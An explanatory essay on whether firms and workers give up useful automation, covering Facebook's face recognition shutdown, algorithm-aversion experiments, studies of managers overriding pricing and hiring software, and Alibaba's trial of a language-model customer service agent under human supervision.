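Facebook used face recognition to suggest whom to tag in photos. In November 2021 the company, newly renamed Meta, announced that it would shut the system down and delete the face templates of more than a billion people. The technology worked, and more than a third of Facebook's daily users had opted in. But Facebook didn't charge for it, and its popularity doesn't show that it added much to advertising revenue.

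The legal risk was much clearer. Illinois requires companies to get written consent before collecting data such as face templates, and lets people claim at least $1,000 per violation. Earlier in 2021, a judge had approved a $650 million settlement between Facebook and its users there. Texas sued the following year and settled for $1.4 billion in 2024. Facebook was weighing large and growing penalties against a benefit that was probably small.

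The Illinois law also applied to other companies, and not all of them gave up the technology. Google paid $100 million to settle a similar case and kept grouping pictures by face in Google Photos. Facebook therefore did more than the law required, and Google suffered no obvious harm from doing less.

Facebook had already switched off tag suggestions once, in Europe in 2012, after Ireland's data protection regulator reviewed them. It brought face recognition back there in 2018 for users who opted in. In October 2024, three months after the Texas settlement, Meta began testing face recognition again. It compared faces in suspicious advertisements with those of the celebrities they seemed to show, and let people locked out of their accounts prove who they were with a video selfie. These uses are narrower than the old one, but the 2021 shutdown wasn't a decision to give up face recognition altogether.

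Facebook took back little decision-making from software when it shut down the old system, which only suggested names for people in photos and left users to decide whether to accept them. The newer system for advertisements may well hand more decisions to software than the old one did.

### Rules for everyone, or systems a firm can spare?

| | Project Nessie | Instacart's tests | RealPage | Facebook |
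|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of profit | Amazon's estimates, as quoted by the FTC | No figure in its announcement | One landlord's rent rises, and continued sales | Popularity, but no known profit |
| Pressure | FTC investigation | Critical report, politicians, reported FTC investigation | Federal and state lawsuits | Lawsuits over privacy |
| Stopped or altered | Paused, or scrapped according to Amazon | Stopped on Instacart | Altered | Stopped |
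| Same rule for rivals | No new rule | No | Partly, through settlements and city bans | Yes in Illinois, but others kept the technology |
| Return | Managers discussed it | None known | Never withdrawn | Yes, in Europe in 2018 and for new uses from 2024 |

One explanation of these cases is that law and public pressure make withdrawing an algorithm practical because they bind all competitors. In the earlier stopping-rule example, a firm whose rivals kept the algorithm would give it up only if the penalty exceeded 8.5. If a rule made the rivals give it up too, the threshold would fall to 2.5. A modest fine on every firm can therefore achieve more than a heavy fine on one firm.

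The British exam boards fit this explanation. They all returned to teachers' assessments together, so none could attract schools by keeping the algorithm. RealPage partly fits it, since the authorities pursued landlords as well as the software company. But the result there was to improve the automation without reducing it, so even a rule that applies to everyone may leave people making no more decisions than before.

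Amazon, Instacart, Facebook and Rite Aid all acted without a new rule that required their competitors to do the same. Facebook went further than the law required of anyone. Rite Aid switched off its face recognition in 2020, after a Reuters investigation. The FTC didn't ban the company from using the technology until 2023, and the five-year ban applied only to Rite Aid.

A better fit for the cases is the explanation that firms give up only what they can spare. Nessie had shrunk to a small share of Amazon's profit, Instacart's tests involved only a few retailers, and Facebook earned its money from advertising. RealPage, by contrast, sold its pricing software as a product and changed it just enough to keep selling it.

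This explanation can account for almost anything, because whenever a firm survives giving up a system, a sceptic can always say the firm could spare it. Testing the idea would require measuring how much a firm depends on each of its systems before the pressure starts, and then seeing which ones it drops. Of these cases, only Nessie has figures that allow even a rough attempt, and those figures come from one side in a lawsuit.

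Both explanations can be true. Pressure on a single firm may be enough to make it drop a system it can spare, but the firm may give up a system it depends on only if a rule also binds its rivals. In that case, we would learn little from voluntary exits about whether firms could give up the systems they depend on most, and more from past industry-wide bans.

Nessie, Instacart's tests and RealPage's software were easier to give up than the systems Kulveit and colleagues worry about, because all three could increase profit by finding out when customers would pay more. A firm that stops using such software gives up profit, but it charges some customers less, so it doesn't drive them to its competitors. Nessie even reduced the number of items Amazon sold. A firm that drops software which does people's work better or more cheaply could lose customers to competitors that keep using it. Amazon's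 pause would therefore be weak evidence about that kind of software, even if the FTC proved every figure in its complaint.

### What a clean case would look like

Suppose an insurer lets software settle a randomly chosen half of its claims while trained staff settle the rest. After two years the software has earned the company $10 million a year more than the staff, counting complaints, legal costs and lost customers. The directors accept these figures. No regulator or court is pressing them to drop the software, and their competitors keep similar software. They still give all the claims back to staff, who continue to settle them five years later.

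Each detail rules out a different explanation for the withdrawal. The random split shows that the software earned more than people doing the same work. The directors accepted the figures, so they didn't drop it by mistake, and no authority intervened, so the choice was theirs. The choice was costly because competitors had similar software, and the five years show that it wasn't just a pause.

A clean test of whether laws make revocation practical would need a different case, in which the software still earned more than people but a law forced every competitor to give it up on the same day. If the firms then stayed in business with people making the decisions, without losing their customers to foreign or unregulated rivals, the law would have made revocation practical. The British exam boards came close to this, but they were awarding grades rather than competing on profit, and almost everyone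 affected by the algorithm thought it had failed.

None of the four companies provides either kind of case. The evidence of profit is strongest for Nessie, and Facebook's withdrawal was the most thorough, but Amazon already had another algorithm to set its prices, and Facebook's users had been approving the tags. The trial in Seattle could establish what Nessie earned and why Amazon stopped using it, but not whether Amazon would have returned those pricing decisions to people, because it never faced that choice.

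## Experiments on people who overrule algorithms

An experiment can fairly compare a system with people doing the same work, which no company case does. Participants and an algorithm forecast the same outcomes, and the researchers know which does better. If the algorithm does, anyone who still relies on human judgement has turned down a superior system. Experiments are therefore the most direct test of whether people reject automation only when it underperforms, although their participants are mostly students, online workers and middle managers rather than chief executives.

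### Watching an algorithm make mistakes

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked 361 people to play admissions officers at a business school. Participants read details of real past applicants, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how well each had done compared with classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same details.

The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw how far off each one was. Another watched the model make 15 forecasts, a third saw both its own results and the model's, and a control group had no practice round. Everyone then chose whether to use the model's forecasts or their own for ten more applicants, and earned $1 for each forecast within five percentile points of the truth.

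People who had watched the model forecast were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it forecast more accurately than they did. In the group that saw both their own results and the model's, participants' forecasts were off by 26.7 points on average and the model's by 23.1. People who had seen the model's results were clearly less confident in it, but seeing their own larger errors hardly changed their confidence in themselves. Relying on their own forecasts would have cost participants an average of 40 cents out of $1.78.

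Four more studies gave similar results. In two of them, people ranked American states by number of airline passengers, and their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. In another, participants chose whether to bet on the model or on a stranger's forecasts. They were more willing to bet on the model than others who had chosen between it and their own forecasts, which suggests that people are more averse to an algorithm when it would replace their own judgement.

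The effect was not always large. In the bigger airline study, among participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to get a forecast exactly right, 63% of those who hadn't seen it perform chose it, compared with 55% of those who had. The other 45% of the second group chose their own forecasts. It is striking that they rated the model higher even after choosing, when people usually try to justify their choice. This is the closest these studies come to showing people knowingly give up a better system, but at most a dollar was at stake, so some may simply have preferred to make the forecasts themselves.

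Strictly speaking, these participants declined to delegate, because their pay had never depended on the model. They also made one choice for all ten forecasts and got no feedback along the way, so they couldn't discover that they had chosen badly. A firm that drops a good system after a poor first year is in much the same position.

### Letting people adjust the forecast

The same three researchers tested a remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). In three studies, people were considerably more likely to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly, and they performed better as a result.

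In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues repeated the test with a newer machine-learning model and a different task. Their 280 participants predicted how many bicycles people would rent in a given hour, and knew that the model was off by 80 bikes on average. When they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, 51% chose to use the model, compared with 74% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 50 bikes. Showing people how the model worked made no significant difference to their choice.

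The average error was 128 bikes in the group that couldn't adjust the forecasts and 110 in the group that could. If the model's error was 80 in the experiment too, people who rejected the fixed version must have been off by about 180. If those who rejected the adjustable version did equally badly, the people who used and adjusted it were off by about 85. On these assumptions, the adjustments made the model's forecasts slightly worse, but allowing them still lowered the group's average error because it persuaded more people to use the model.

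A firm could get staff to accept software by letting them make small corrections while leaving nearly all of the decision to the algorithm. Staff would feel more in control, but they would regain very little control.

### People who prefer the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite of aversion. In six experiments, people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than another person. The preference was weaker when people chose between an algorithm and their own judgement, and among people with forecasting experience.

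The two sets of results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Participants who got advice from an algorithm usually had not seen it fail, and they could combine the advice with their own view. Dietvorst's participants had to rely entirely on one forecaster, and they became more averse to the model after seeing its mistakes. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) similarly summarises the later research as showing that attitudes depend on context and that aversion is often stronger among experts in the field.

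Together, these findings suggest that managers are more willing to accept a new system than to keep trusting it after it makes mistakes. Experienced managers may also be the quickest to overrule it, and they are the most likely to have the authority to do so.

### Overrides at work

*Discretion in the Loop* (2025), on college advising, argues that experiments with online workers often leave out what real decision-makers know and the institutions they work in. An employee who overrules software may have information that the software lacks.

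In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that had introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red. Managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they liked. People hired after the test was introduced stayed about 25% longer, which mattered because the median worker left after 99 days and the firms had to train each replacement.

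Managers often overrode the test, for example by hiring a yellow applicant when a higher-rated green one was available. When a manager's override rate was one standard deviation higher (a measure of the usual spread between managers), their hires stayed 6% to 7% less time. At locations with an override rate one standard deviation above average, the test lengthened stays by only about 9%.

The study is observational, since nobody randomly assigned managers the freedom to overrule the test. Managers who overruled it more often may have had weaker green applicants, or may have hired yellow applicants after green ones turned down offers, which the data don't record. Hoffman and colleagues tried to rule out these explanations by comparing managers at the same location who faced similar applicants. They also found that people whom managers had passed over in favour of a red applicant and hired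 later stayed 12% to 14% longer than the red applicant. When managers had hired yellow applicants ahead of green ones, the difference was only 4% and too imprecise to establish anything. Output data, available for about a quarter of workers, showed no sign that managers were trading a shorter stay for higher productivity.

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) provides stronger evidence of cause and effect. A retailer of replacement car parts tested what happened when its merchants could override a data-driven tool. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. But merchants did better than the tool on products with growing sales, and worse on mature and declining ones. This is probably because a new product has little sales history for software to learn from, while a merchant may already know why customers want it.

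Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, tested which overrides were worth keeping. Its algorithm sets discounts separately for each country, and managers can override it with a bigger discount, which then applies in every country. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two randomised experiments in which the company blocked some of these overrides without telling the managers who proposed them.

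The first experiment covered about 32,000 products and tested blocking only the overrides that Zalando's software predicted would do worst. Blocking them raised prices by 30% and cut revenue by 60%, but increased profit by 237%. The profit increase is so large in percentage terms partly because, under the managers' prices, one half of these items made a loss on average. The second experiment covered about 650,000 products and blocked every override in the treatment group. Revenue on the affected items fell by 38%, but profit showed no significant change, because good and bad overrides roughly cancelled out. Blocking the overrides that the software rated above the median reduced profit.

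| Setting | Type of evidence | Effect of overrides | Where they helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring at 15 firms | Observational | Shorter stays for the hires of managers who overrode more | No clear case |
| Car-parts retailer | Field experiment | 5.77% lower profitability | Products with growing sales |
| Zalando, worst-rated overrides | Randomised experiment | Lower profit, higher revenue | No clear case |
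| Zalando, all overrides | Randomised experiment | Higher revenue, no significant effect on profit | Overrides the software rated above the median |

The Zalando experiments lasted about two weeks each. A deep discount can clear stock that the company would otherwise have to sell at a loss later in the season, and a test that short would miss this benefit. Even so, the results show that managers' overrides reflect both useful knowledge and costly mistakes, and that a firm can partly tell the two apart in advance.

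*AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it. The paper also suggests that employees may overrule software because always following it could make them look lazy or unnecessary. They could then overrule it even when they believe the software is better.

### A current AI system under human supervision

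Most of this research used statistical models that produce a number. In August 2024, the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba tested a system built on a large language model that talks to customers and resolves their problems. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses the trial, which involved 647 service workers and about 680,000 chats. Some workers supervised the AI on standardised enquiries and could take over a chat at any time, while the rest handled every chat themselves.

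The AI shortened chats and had little effect on how often customers came back with the same problem, but customers gave substantially lower ratings to chats that were eligible for AI. Workers preserved the quality of service when they took over problems the AI couldn't handle. They were much less successful when the software brought them in because the customer was already annoyed, and in those chats they wrote fewer messages and offered fewer solutions. They did better when they stepped in early on their own judgement.

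Pay may have discouraged workers from stepping in early. For enquiries eligible for AI, they earned the same whether they or the AI did the work, and Alibaba paid its usual quality bonus only on other enquiries. A worker who stepped in early therefore did more work for no extra pay. In the bikes experiment, by contrast, participants earned more by being accurate.

The day after the trial ended, Alibaba gave the system to all its workers. That was too soon for a full analysis, so the company had probably already decided to do so. The decision was defensible because workers could give more attention to the remaining chats, and service across all chats became faster with no material change in quality. Alibaba kept the system even though the AI's own chats received lower ratings.

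The newer studies support the older findings that people accept an algorithm more readily when they can adjust it and that human intervention helps in some situations but not in others. Neither the bikes experiment nor Alibaba's trial tested whether people abandon a language model after watching it err, so the central finding from 2015 is less certain for such systems. Language models have also improved considerably since August 2024, so people should see fewer mistakes, though they may also be less patient with those that remain.

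### From employees to firms

Individuals clearly do reject systems that outperform them. This is evidence against the claim that people revoke automation only when it actually underperforms. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that they revoke it only when they believe it underperforms, because most people in these studies could have thought they would beat the algorithm. The main exception is the airline forecasters who rated the model above themselves and still rejected it.

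Firms can also measure what such mistakes cost, which an individual usually can't. The car-parts retailer and Zalando both compared decisions with and without overrides. This works best for a firm that makes thousands of similar decisions and can divide them at random between the two conditions. Zillow's managers allegedly raised the software's offers in all markets at once, which left the company without a comparison group.

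A firm that has measured the loss can limit its employees' discretion. Zalando did this during its trials, and Huelden and colleagues propose blocking only the overrides that the software predicts will do badly. An article from Columbia Business School describes a company whose sales staff could adjust prices locally. An analysis found that central prices optimised for each market could have raised the company's profits by up to 27%. The article adds that hotels, retailers and others have moved from local discretion to central pricing. Hoffman and colleagues also suggest limiting discretion, but warn that this could demoralise managers and would waste the knowledge of those with good reasons to disagree with the test.

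Kesavan and Kushwaha write that most firms still let managers override data-driven tools. The manuscript of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* cites a 2003 survey of 240 firms, many of which did not use algorithms for forecasting, although those that did made fewer errors. The firms that used algorithms might have been better run and forecast more accurately anyway, but the survey suggests that companies can go without a useful tool for years. Some firms may keep overrides to guard against a rare but expensive software failure, which a short experiment would probably miss.

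Limits on discretion apply to employees, not to the executives who decide whether to keep a system. Nobody at Zalando could have quietly blocked a decision by its chief executive to scrap the pricing algorithm. If executives react to visible errors as Dietvorst's participants did, they may withdraw some systems that would have earned more than people making the same decisions. Boards and shareholders can object, but they would need to know how much the system earned, and the executive who wants to drop it may not have had that measured.

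The participants also had no competitors to replace them when they did badly. Those who bet on themselves lost about a fifth to two-fifths of their expected bonus, and a firm might not be able to lose that share of its profit for long. Dietvorst and colleagues also accept that people would choose an algorithm they had seen err if its advantage were large enough, but their studies don't show how large. Aversion is therefore most likely to cause exits when a system is only somewhat better than people and still makes visible mistakes.
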